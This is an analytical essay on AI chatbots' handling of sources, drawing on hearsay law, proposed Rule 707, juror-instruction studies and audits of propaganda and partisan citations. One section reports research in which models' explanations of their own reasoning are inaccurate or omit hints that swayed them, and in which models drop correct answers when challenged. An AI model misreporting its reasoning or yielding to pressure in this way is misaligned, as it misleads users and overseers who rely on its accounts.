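NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One loaded question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

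*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (about 7%) failed completely, meaning they never challenged the propaganda story. Of 120 first pages of search results, 18 (15%) failed because their only relevant links repeated the story uncritically.

These percentages allow only a rough comparison. Chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, so around 33 further answers were muddled, which NPR also treats as a kind of failure. The standard for search was also lenient, because a page passed if it had one accurate link among several false ones, although a reader might have clicked on a false one. With only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could change the rates considerably. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

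Filtering out state-controlled and state-aligned sites does not seem to explain the chatbots' advantage, because AI answers cited them at about the same rate as the search results did. In some answers, the chatbot visibly assessed the source. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Allowing such sites still carries a risk, because they appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

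Some of the success may also have come from fact-checking by other people. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed but only 76% of the others. A chatbot that finds a fact-check relies mostly on one good source, which is easier than judging ten doubtful ones.

Performance also varied between products. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, and most of the summaries on Microsoft's Bing did not debunk the story. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, The Decoder reports, the share of answers repeating false claims ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 47% in a year. Anyone choosing between filtering sources and weighing them would therefore need to know how well the particular system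 weighs them.

Weighing a source fails if the system misidentifies it. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. A filter that admits established magazines could have let the story through for the same reason.

Chatbots did worse in other tests on the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is less informative because it combines several standards, some of which are matters of judgement.

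### Whether a classification survives rewording

A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how the user asks. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. The best got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but their accuracy fell 11 to 13 points when they had to answer freely. Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), also mentions "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

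This is a problem for categories as well as for weighing. Richter values categories for their predictability, but they are predictable only if whoever applies them classifies the same statement the same way each time. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Framing QA*, using problems from law, medicine and finance, including 94 about hearsay. Each hearsay problem describes a piece of evidence and the issue in the case, and the model must decide whether the evidence meets the basic definition of hearsay, ignoring all exceptions.

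The researchers turned each of these problems into about 60 yes-or-no questions. For Tom's brother and the cancelled flight, the questions might include "Is this hearsay?", "This is not hearsay, correct?" and versions that first mention a fact pointing towards one answer. The evidence stays the same, so a model that can apply the definition should get all of them right.

The published scores combine hearsay with the other yes-or-no problems. Nine models answered between 52% and 61% of the individual questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. No model answered all versions of any problem correctly. Most did better when the right answer was yes, which suggests a tendency to answer yes.

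The all-versions standard is severe. If a model got each question right 95% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would pass few of the hearsay problems:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 5%

The low scores on individual questions are therefore more informative. But the models were all openly available, had at most 70 billion parameters, and had to answer immediately without reasoning. Current commercial models may be much more consistent. Developers could test this by asking a system in several different wordings to classify the same page, and could send any page it classifies inconsistently for closer review.

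Kim and colleagues did not test case-by-case weighing, but it could easily be more fragile than classification. If the wording of a question can change a yes-or-no classification, it can presumably also change a judgement about motive, timing and purpose, which has no single right answer to check against.

### Six sources on a collapsed bridge

Suppose a bridge has collapsed and a reader asks whether a crack in one of its supports was the cause. An AI system finds six sources, all invented for this example. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the crack was the cause, a probability of 25%. Each likelihood ratio in the table takes into account the sources listed above it.

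| Source | Content | Category filter | Ratio after weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection log, three weeks before | An eastern support has a crack | Admits it as a routine record | 4 |
| Operator's press release, next day | An overloaded lorry caused the collapse | Excludes it | 0.67 |
| Operator's admission, a week later | It had postponed repairing the crack | Admits it as a statement against interest | 2 |
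| Eyewitness post, a minute after | The east end fell first, with little traffic on it | Admits it as a present sense impression | 2 |
| News report, next day | An unnamed official blames the crack | Excludes it, because no exception covers the official | 1.2 |
| Page by a maker of bridge sensors | The crack was to blame, and sensors would have found it | Excludes it | 1 |

**The category filter** borrows the reasoning behind the exceptions and ignores technicalities such as whether a declarant is available. It leaves three sources:

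1/3 × 4 × 2 × 2 ≈ 5.3, a probability of about 84%

The answer would describe the crack, the postponed repair and where the bridge gave way but leave out the lorry, so the reader would not learn that the operator disputes the cause.

**Factor-by-factor weighing** uses all six, with section 4 of the 1995 Act as a guide. The log predates any dispute, and the system can open the original. The post was written close to the event and is apparently first-hand. The operator has a motive to blame someone else, so its press release is weak evidence. The operator would blame a lorry with probability 0.9 if a lorry was the cause and 0.6 if the crack was, and dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives the ratio of 0.67. The news report involves multiple hearsay, and the official may only have read the log. The sensor company wrote its page for a purpose, and would have written much the same page whatever the cause.

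1/3 × 4 × 0.67 × 2 × 2 × 1.2 × 1 ≈ 4.3, a probability of about 81%

The probability is almost the same as with the filter, but the answer could now report the operator's explanation as the operator's explanation.

**With no filter and no weighing**, the system treats all six sources as independent and equally good. If each has a ratio of 4 in favour of whatever it supports:

1/3 × 4⁵ × 1/4 ≈ 85, a probability of about 99%

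The answer would state that the crack caused the collapse, with far more confidence than the evidence allows. It would also be easy to manipulate. If five websites reprinted the press release, the same arithmetic would give 1/3 × 4⁵ × (1/4)⁶ = 1/12, a probability of about 8%. The results of the other two methods would not change.

The choice between the filter and weighing matters more when a source is unusual. Suppose the news report adds that the unnamed official is an engineer who spent the morning examining the broken support. The filter still excludes the report, just as a strict reading of the exceptions would have excluded the article about the Selma fire. A system that weighs sources could raise the report's ratio from 1.2 to 5, which would raise the probability from 81% to about 95%.

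But suppose instead that the official is still unidentified and the system wrongly gives the sensor company's page a ratio of 4 instead of 1. The probability again rises to about 95%, this time without justification. The filter would have prevented this mistake, and a reader who saw only the final answer could not tell whether the rise was justified.

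## Whether an AI system resembles a witness, an expert or an instrument

An AI system that writes "the operator blames an overloaded lorry" is repeating a source. If it weighs six sources and writes "a crack probably caused the collapse", it is drawing its own conclusion, and US evidence law has no settled category for that. The system could be compared to a witness who repeats what others said, an expert, or an instrument such as a thermometer. Each comparison suggests a different standard for citing sources.

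### *Malia v. State Farm* and the missing declarant

Rule 801 covers only a person's assertions. A thermometer reading is not one, so a party can offer it without a hearsay exception. Courts have extended this reasoning to AI.

In *Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), a policyholder sued an insurer for wrongly refusing a claim. The insurer's evidence included a wind report from a system that combined storm models with AI, radar data and "real-world observations" (internetcases, *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*). The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. A federal court in Tennessee disagreed, citing a consensus among appeals courts that machine-generated data is not a statement under Rule 801.

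The court relied on an earlier case about fax transmission logs, but those logs only record what a machine did, while the wind report contained conclusions about past weather. Some of the "real-world observations" may also have come from people. If a volunteer had phoned in an estimate of a gust, the report would have contained a statement from a person nobody could question in court. internetcases predicts that courts will look at where the content came from, so the hearsay rule would still apply to a person's claims if software merely reworded them.

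By that reasoning, most of what an AI system cites is still hearsay. A blogger who wrote that a museum is free on Sundays remains the declarant when an AI answer paraphrases the post. The rule doesn't cover what the system adds, such as a conclusion it draws from several pages.

California's hearsay rule has the same gap as the federal rules because it also requires a human declarant, according to the Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts*. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 partly addresses the gap in English criminal courts. If a machine's account of a fact depends on information from a person, the court can admit it only on proof that the information was accurate. *Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (Zhou, 2025) applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots' opinions, using "chatbot testimony" as a metaphor.

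### Bellin's proposal to treat AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, who earlier proposed an exception for electronic messages, wants to close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces the abstract of the article, which the *Harvard Law Review* will publish. Bellin's argument runs as follows:

1. Experts who use AI tools must already show that the tools are reliable.
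2. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.
3. The rules do generally stop the officer from repeating what another person concluded.
4. If AI statements counted as hearsay, the officer could repeat them only under an exception.
5. The exceptions are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Haub Advocacy, a blog at Pace University's law school, points out that the hearsay rules were written for human speech and that several exceptions depend on human motives or emotions.

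| Exception | How it might apply to an AI statement |
|---|---|
| Business records | Could cover a routine log that a company relies on |
| Statement against interest | Does not fit, because the system has no money or liberty at stake |
| Excited utterance | Does not fit, because the reasoning depends on human shock |
| Opposing party's statement | Could cover a company's own chatbot |
| Residual exception | Could cover any output with enough signs of trustworthiness |

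A company's chatbot is the easiest case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The dispute was about misleading advice, not hearsay, but it would also be odd to let a company disown its chatbot's words when an opponent offers them as evidence.

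Courts would probably use the residual exception to decide whether to admit most other output. A judge would then have to decide whether the particular output was trustworthy, which is roughly what a separate rule on AI reliability would require. Bellin's proposal would still change the default, because the officer's testimony about ChatGPT would be inadmissible until somebody justified admitting it.

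In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee reasons that the hearsay rule fits AI badly because courts deal with hearsay through cross-examination, which is impossible for an AI process. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the hearsay rule also applies to statements by people who have died and can't be cross-examined. But excluding a living person's remark gives a party a reason to call that person as a witness, whereas there is nobody equivalent to call if a court excludes ChatGPT's conclusion. Excluding the conclusion could at most push the party to produce the documents behind it, or an expert.

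Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machines with absent declarants and with animals that convey information, such as tracking dogs. Cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in any of them, and Roth argues that evidence law gives litigants too few other ways to scrutinise them. The argument supports Bellin's comparison but suggests that changing the definition of hearsay would not be enough.

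Treating an AI system as a witness would set a strict standard for attribution. A witness who repeats Susan's remark must have heard it and must say that it was Susan's. An AI system would likewise have to open a page before citing it, which the model in the PayPal example did not do, and name whoever made the claim. It would also have to separate its own conclusions from what its sources say, so that a reader could tell "the log records a crack" from "the crack caused the collapse". The comparison gives little help in judging the claim about what caused the collapse, because Rule 701 generally bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge.

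### Experts and the sources their field relies on

Experts may give such opinions and may base them on hearsay. Under Rule 703, the facts behind an expert's opinion need not be admissible if experts in the field "would reasonably rely on those kinds of facts or data". The Advisory Committee's original note gives the example of a doctor who uses statements from patients and relatives, reports from nurses and other doctors, and X-rays. Doctors make life-and-death decisions based on this information, so a court can accept it too.

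Under the same note, an "accidentologist" could not rely on bystanders' statements to work out where two cars collided. The bystanders are much like the informants in *Johnson v. Lutz*, and an expert's reliance on their statements does not make those statements more accurate.

Rule 703 suggests that AI systems should match their sources to the subject. An answer about a drug dose should rest on clinical guidelines or reviews of trials, because doctors rely on those. A tenants' forum may be a better source than anything official on whether a particular block of flats has cold bedrooms. A single ranking of websites by prestige would pick the wrong source for one of these questions.

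Another part of Rule 703 is a poor fit for AI systems. If an expert has relied on inadmissible material, the party offering the opinion can show that material to the jury only if its value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. This limit keeps parties from using experts to get hearsay before the jury. Readers of AI answers, however, need to see the sources because they can't check a conclusion without them.

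In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert testified about drug tests that another analyst had done. The state argued that the absent analyst's records were offered only to explain the expert's opinion. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the records supported the opinion only if they were true. Similarly, if an AI system links to a page beside the sentence "the crack caused the collapse", the page supports that sentence only if what it states is correct, so a bad source can't be excused as background.

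According to the Advisory Committee's May report, lower courts disagree about whether *Smith* also stops prosecution experts from relying on such records without disclosing them, though most have held that it does. The committee postponed any change to Rule 703 because the Supreme Court will probably have to settle the question.

Rule 803(18) lets a party read out a statement from a treatise, periodical or pamphlet if an expert relies on it in testimony or is asked about it in cross-examination. An expert or the judge must also recognise the publication as a reliable authority. Jurors hear the passage but do not take the publication into the jury room. The committee trusted treatises because their authors have no stake in the case and write for professionals who would expose mistakes. It still wanted an expert present because jurors might misapply a technical passage.

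When an AI system quotes a dose from a medical textbook, the dose may assume healthy kidneys, and the patient reading it may not know to ask. Under the expert comparison, the system would have to explain the conditions attached to the passage as well as quote it accurately. It would also need the competence to do so, and fluent writing about kidneys does not show that the system understands them.

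### Proposed Rule 707

Courts do not assume that a human expert is competent. Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it will probably help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. The rule already covers experts who use AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help create a report.

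Rule 702 does not clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. For example, a technician might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. In August 2025 the rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if those requirements would apply to a human giving the same evidence.

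The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records testimony on the proposal at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to the committee's May report, some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system.

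On May 7, 2026 the committee considered several redrafts and preferred one with these changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated, and defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof is enough, such as convincing validation tests.
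- The other side must receive reasonable notice.

The draft note says judges should usually exclude output from systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. It says a party can overcome the problem with expert testimony on how the machine was trained and validation studies showing that it rarely errs. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

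The committee then decided to consult technology experts before publishing the redraft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was now more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston (PolicyRisk, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*, 2026). Before the symposium on the draft, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which mainly represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, had urged the committee to ask whether jurors could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*).

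The rule looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about how to define AI and the burden on litigators. Bellin's abstract, posted on the day of the Boston meeting, treats the original proposal as dead.

A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would deal with deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images passed off as genuine. The committee has held it in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced it.

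Even if Rule 707 never takes effect, its central idea is useful for AI answers. How much support a claim needs depends on the kind of claim. A link to the inspection log is enough to support "the log records a crack". For "the crack caused the collapse", the reader also needs to know what facts the system used, how it inferred the cause from them, and how often it answers such questions correctly.

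### Roth's black box dangers

That last question treats the system as an instrument. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in the 2017 article *Machine Testimony* that courts confuse matters by forcing machine evidence into categories such as hearsay or the methods of a human expert. Some machines, like witnesses, convey information that is only as good as its source, but they go wrong in different ways. Roth replaces the hearsay dangers with "black box dangers", which can come from the machine itself or from the people who design it, supply its inputs or operate it.

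| Danger | Example outside AI citation | Example in an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood by design | Volkswagen's software, which cut emissions fully only during official tests | A system built to recommend its developer's products |
| Inarticulateness | A printout that gives a number without its unit | A link that could belong to any of three sentences |
| Unsound analysis | A DNA program applied to a kind of sample nobody tested it on | Three copies of one press release counted as independent sources |

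An AI answer is still subject to faulty memory and insincerity, because the blogger behind a cited page can forget or lie. The system that repeats the blogger's claims adds its own risks, the black box dangers.

Roth's remedies include rules for how people build and operate machines, disclosure before trial, letting the other side run its own tests, and sometimes requiring corroboration. The 2016 murder trial of Oral Hillary in New York shows why testing helps. One DNA program, STRmix, linked Hillary to a sample from the victim, while another, TrueAllele, did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result and later acquitted Hillary. Questioning the technician who ran one of the programs could not have revealed the disagreement.

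Existing law requires less, since Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses law professor Edward Imwinkelried's call to abolish that provision. Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, the provision would remain, but meeting its low threshold would not be enough to show reliability.

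Ontario is closer to Roth's approach. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules under which a court may require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and evidence that it is reliable. Disclosure is not automatic, because prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, warns that if a party withholds the prompts, the court may exclude the evidence.

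An instrument standard for AI citation would require developers to record the queries, the pages opened and the model version, and to publish error rates that outsiders can check. The draft note to Rule 707 says that testing should take place in circumstances similar to those of the case at hand. A system that cites football results accurately may do badly on drug interactions, so a patient could learn little from a single overall error rate.

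Cheng and Nunn made a similar case for testing the processes behind business records. But testing an AI system doesn't test its sources. A thermometer measures the air directly, whereas an AI system that makes no citation errors can still repeat a blogger's mistake. The witness standard should therefore apply to the claims the system repeats, and the instrument standard to how accurately it repeats them.

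### Whether repeated questioning works as cross-examination

The committee's remark that an AI process cannot be cross-examined is true of a wind model but less obviously true of a chatbot, which answers any question. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested a form of cross-examination in *LM vs LM* (2023). One language model generated a factual claim, and a second acted as examiner, generating follow-up questions and checking for contradictions. If the claim was that a museum opened in 1901, the examiner's questions might include who designed the building and when that architect died. The method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it flagged were false.

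A simpler method is to ask the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) grouped a model's repeated answers by meaning and measured how widely they were spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero, and it rises as their meanings become more varied. Given one right and one wrong answer, the measure gave the wrong one the higher score about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

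Both methods detect invention better than they detect a bad source. Suppose a model gives the same answer five times with probability 0.9 if a claim is true. If the claim is false because the model is guessing, it repeats itself with probability 0.1. If the claim is false because the model has read an outdated page, it repeats itself with probability 0.9. With these invented figures, the likelihood ratio of five matching answers is:

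all errors are guesses: 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9  
all errors come from bad sources: 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1  
half of each: 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.8

A system that kept finding the old PayPal article would have named Alex Chriss every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch errors a model makes consistently. As AI systems rely more on search and less on memory, a larger share of their errors may be consistent in this way.

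Hostile questioning can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. The challenges contained no information, so a good witness would have ignored them. Newer models may change their answers less often, but a retraction obtained this way does not prove that the first answer was wrong.

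The law normally allows leading questions in cross-examination because a hostile witness can resist them, but an AI model may simply follow them. Lauwers, the judge in Wilbur's report, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The two prompts would produce materially different results. It is better to ask neutral questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't match its answers to earlier ones.

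Asking a model why it gave an answer is even less informative. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one.

In another Anthropic study that year, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. A lawyer who asked these models what had influenced them would often have received an incomplete answer.

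Users can question the model, but not the declarant, the person who made the statement it cites. If a blog post doesn't make clear whether the blogger visited on a special open day, asking the model more questions may only lead it to guess.

### Whether the cited sources shaped the answer

A human expert can at least try to say which documents led to an opinion. A model's citations appear to do the same, but they may only identify pages that agree with its answer. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, in which a few copied words were enough to move a citation to an irrelevant page, found this for 3% to 15% of claims. Jonas Wallat and colleagues found it for up to 57% of citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the test, so neither result is a safe estimate for a current commercial system.

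A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a system has read a travel blog and a museum's price list, and both list Sunday admission as free.

| Sources available | Probability of answering "free on Sundays" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Price list only | 0.88 |
| Blog only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

The system depended on having at least one of the two sources, but this shows only when both are removed, because removing either one alone barely changes the answer. A reliable test therefore has to remove sources in different combinations.

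ContextCite, a method by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), does this. It removes random sets of passages a few dozen times, records how likely the model remains to give its original answer, and fits a simple formula:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if the passage was present and 0 if it was not, and each w estimates how much that passage contributed. A system could compare the passages with the largest weights against the ones it cited. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. Because the formula adds up separate contributions, it only approximates cases like the museum example, where either source alone would be enough.

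Removing the passages a model was given doesn't remove what it learned in training. If the answer stays the same without any of them, the model probably relied on memory, and an honest answer would present the citation as a check made afterward. OLMoTrace (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there. Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models.

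A page found afterwards can still be good evidence. A doctor who remembers a dose and then confirms it in a guideline has given the patient a sound reason to believe it. The danger lies in looking only for agreement. Suppose a page chosen without regard to its conclusion supports a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 12. Now suppose the system goes through 20 independent pages and cites any one that agrees:

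probability of finding support if the claim is true: 1 − 0.4²⁰ ≈ 1  
probability of finding support if the claim is false: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64  
likelihood ratio: 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6

The reader sees the same link in both cases, but it is much weaker evidence in the second. The 19 or so pages that the system did not cite would reveal the difference, because most would support a true claim and hardly any would support a false one. A system that checks its memory against the web should therefore count the pages that contradict the claim or don't mention it, as well as the one it cites.

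## How to present a cited source to the reader

When a judge admits hearsay, the other side can still challenge it and the judge can still restrict its use. An AI answer has no opposing side or judge, so the answer has to include whatever they would have told a jury about a source, because most readers will never learn it otherwise.

### What courts do with hearsay they have admitted

Suppose a court admits Susan's remark on the phone, "Tom's just walked past the bakery," and she does not testify. Rule 806 lets Tom's lawyer attack her credibility with any evidence that would have been admissible for that purpose if she had testified. The lawyer could show that Susan has a grudge against Tom or a conviction for fraud. If she told a neighbour the next day that she hadn't seen Tom for weeks, the lawyer can prove that too. A witness in court would normally get a chance to explain the contradiction,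 but Rule 806 doesn't require this for Susan because she isn't there. If the lawyer can find her, he can call her as a witness and question her as if on cross-examination.

When jurors may use a remark for only one purpose, as with the brother's cancelled flight, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell them so if a party asks in time. Lawyers call this a limiting instruction. A stricter instruction, to disregard, tells jurors to ignore evidence they should never have heard.

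Some hearsay also requires advance notice, as under Rule 807, which gives the opponent time to investigate the declarant.

### Whether jurors follow limiting instructions

Many judges have doubted that these instructions work. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, thought they required "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else". Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) argues that such cynicism goes too far. It lists 33 published experiments on mock jurors, with very mixed results. In a 1959 study, an instruction to ignore a driver's insurance led jurors to award more damages. In several later studies, jurors followed the judge's instructions.

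The largest summary, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), is more consistent. It combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after the judge told jurors to ignore it, but only slightly. The effect was even smaller when the judge gave a reason that jurors could appreciate, such as that the evidence was unreliable.

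Three of the experiments on Sklansky's list show what kind of reason helps:

- Kerri Pickel (1995) found that mock jurors disregarded hearsay when told to, whether or not the judge explained the law.
- Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers (1997) found that jurors disregarded a wiretap if they learned that it was unreliable. They did so less consistently if the objection was that the police had obtained it illegally.
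- Steven Fein and colleagues (1997) found that jurors followed the instruction only when they had cause to suspect the motives of whoever had introduced the evidence.

All three tested instructions to disregard. Limiting instructions did worse, though they are closer to what an AI answer needs, since its readers should usually keep a claim in mind as somebody's claim. Judging by Sklansky's summaries, 11 of the 33 experiments tested a limiting instruction, and only two of those reported any success. Most of the failures involved a defendant's earlier conviction, which jurors were typically supposed to use only in judging whether he was a truthful witness.

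Sklansky points out that some of these tests were unfair. In a bank robbery case, the researchers told jurors to use an earlier conviction only to help identify the robber. Jurors could follow that instruction and still reason that a man with a record had probably done it.

A newer experiment tried to strengthen the standard instruction. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave 624 mock jurors a murder case in which some of them learned of the defendant's old conviction. A plain instruction to disregard it made no significant difference. Other jurors received the instruction along with four extra measures:

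1. They promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence.
2. They wrote advice for future jurors on how to do so.
3. The judge explained why such an old conviction was less relevant.
4. The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had raised it because its case was weak.

The odds of a guilty vote were 1.47 times as high with the plain instruction as with the full package. This is weak evidence, because the result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). The conviction also made no significant difference to verdicts, so there may have been no bias to remove.

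A general notice that "sources may be biased" is unlikely to help readers much. A specific reason to doubt a specific claim seems more promising, especially if the reason concerns the speaker's motives or reliability. Readers may also find it harder than jurors do to limit a claim's influence on them. Deliberation seems to help jurors follow instructions because they remind one another of what the judge said, but most people read AI answers alone.

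### How readers use citations

A link lets readers investigate a source, but few use it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits.

People do not check references much more often in experiments. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students still gave most systems more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but being asked to judge accuracy should have made them check more than usual.

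Readers trust an answer more when it has citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked their own questions and rated the trustworthiness of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either web pages found by searching for the answer's text or random pages found for other people's questions.

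Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. Answers whose random citations were checked had an average rating of 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking therefore seems to cancel the undeserved trust, although people who check may already have been more suspicious.

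Most readers take a citation as a sign of quality and never check it. Any fact about a source that would change how much they believe the claim should be in the sentence itself, because only a minority will see a hover preview.

### The NewsGuard audit of election answers

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard tested how chatbots handled partisan websites that resemble local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on September 25. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site.

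| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are based on 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a rate by about four points and the smaller differences mean little. Of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, only one identified the site as partisan. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

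Readers could learn little from the sites' names. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned organisation, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, had reported both facts in August and had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

A likelihood ratio shows what the missing disclosure can cost. Suppose a site reports that a senator missed half of last year's votes, and a reader starts at even odds. An independent local newspaper would run the story with probability 0.4 if it was true and 0.04 if it was false. A site that the senator's opponents fund would run it with probability 0.8 if it was true and 0.4 if it was false. With these invented figures:

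reader assumes an independent newspaper: 0.4 ÷ 0.04 = 10, a probability of about 91%  
reader knows who funds the site: 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, a probability of about 67%

The story is still some evidence, so the system need not hide it. It does need to tell the reader who published it.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in the audit, which advertises the need for its browser extension. The extension costs $4.95 a month and displays NewsGuard's source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard also built the test around 12 sites it chose, so ordinary voters may come across those sites less often than the 48.2% suggests. Even so, other people can repeat the prompts and easily check whether an answer identifies a site's owner. The audit did not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

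Other tests before the election support the same conclusion. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a *Washington Post* investigation of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built voter guide controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited the guide for 22% of the newspaper's test questions about the election, and Copilot for 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

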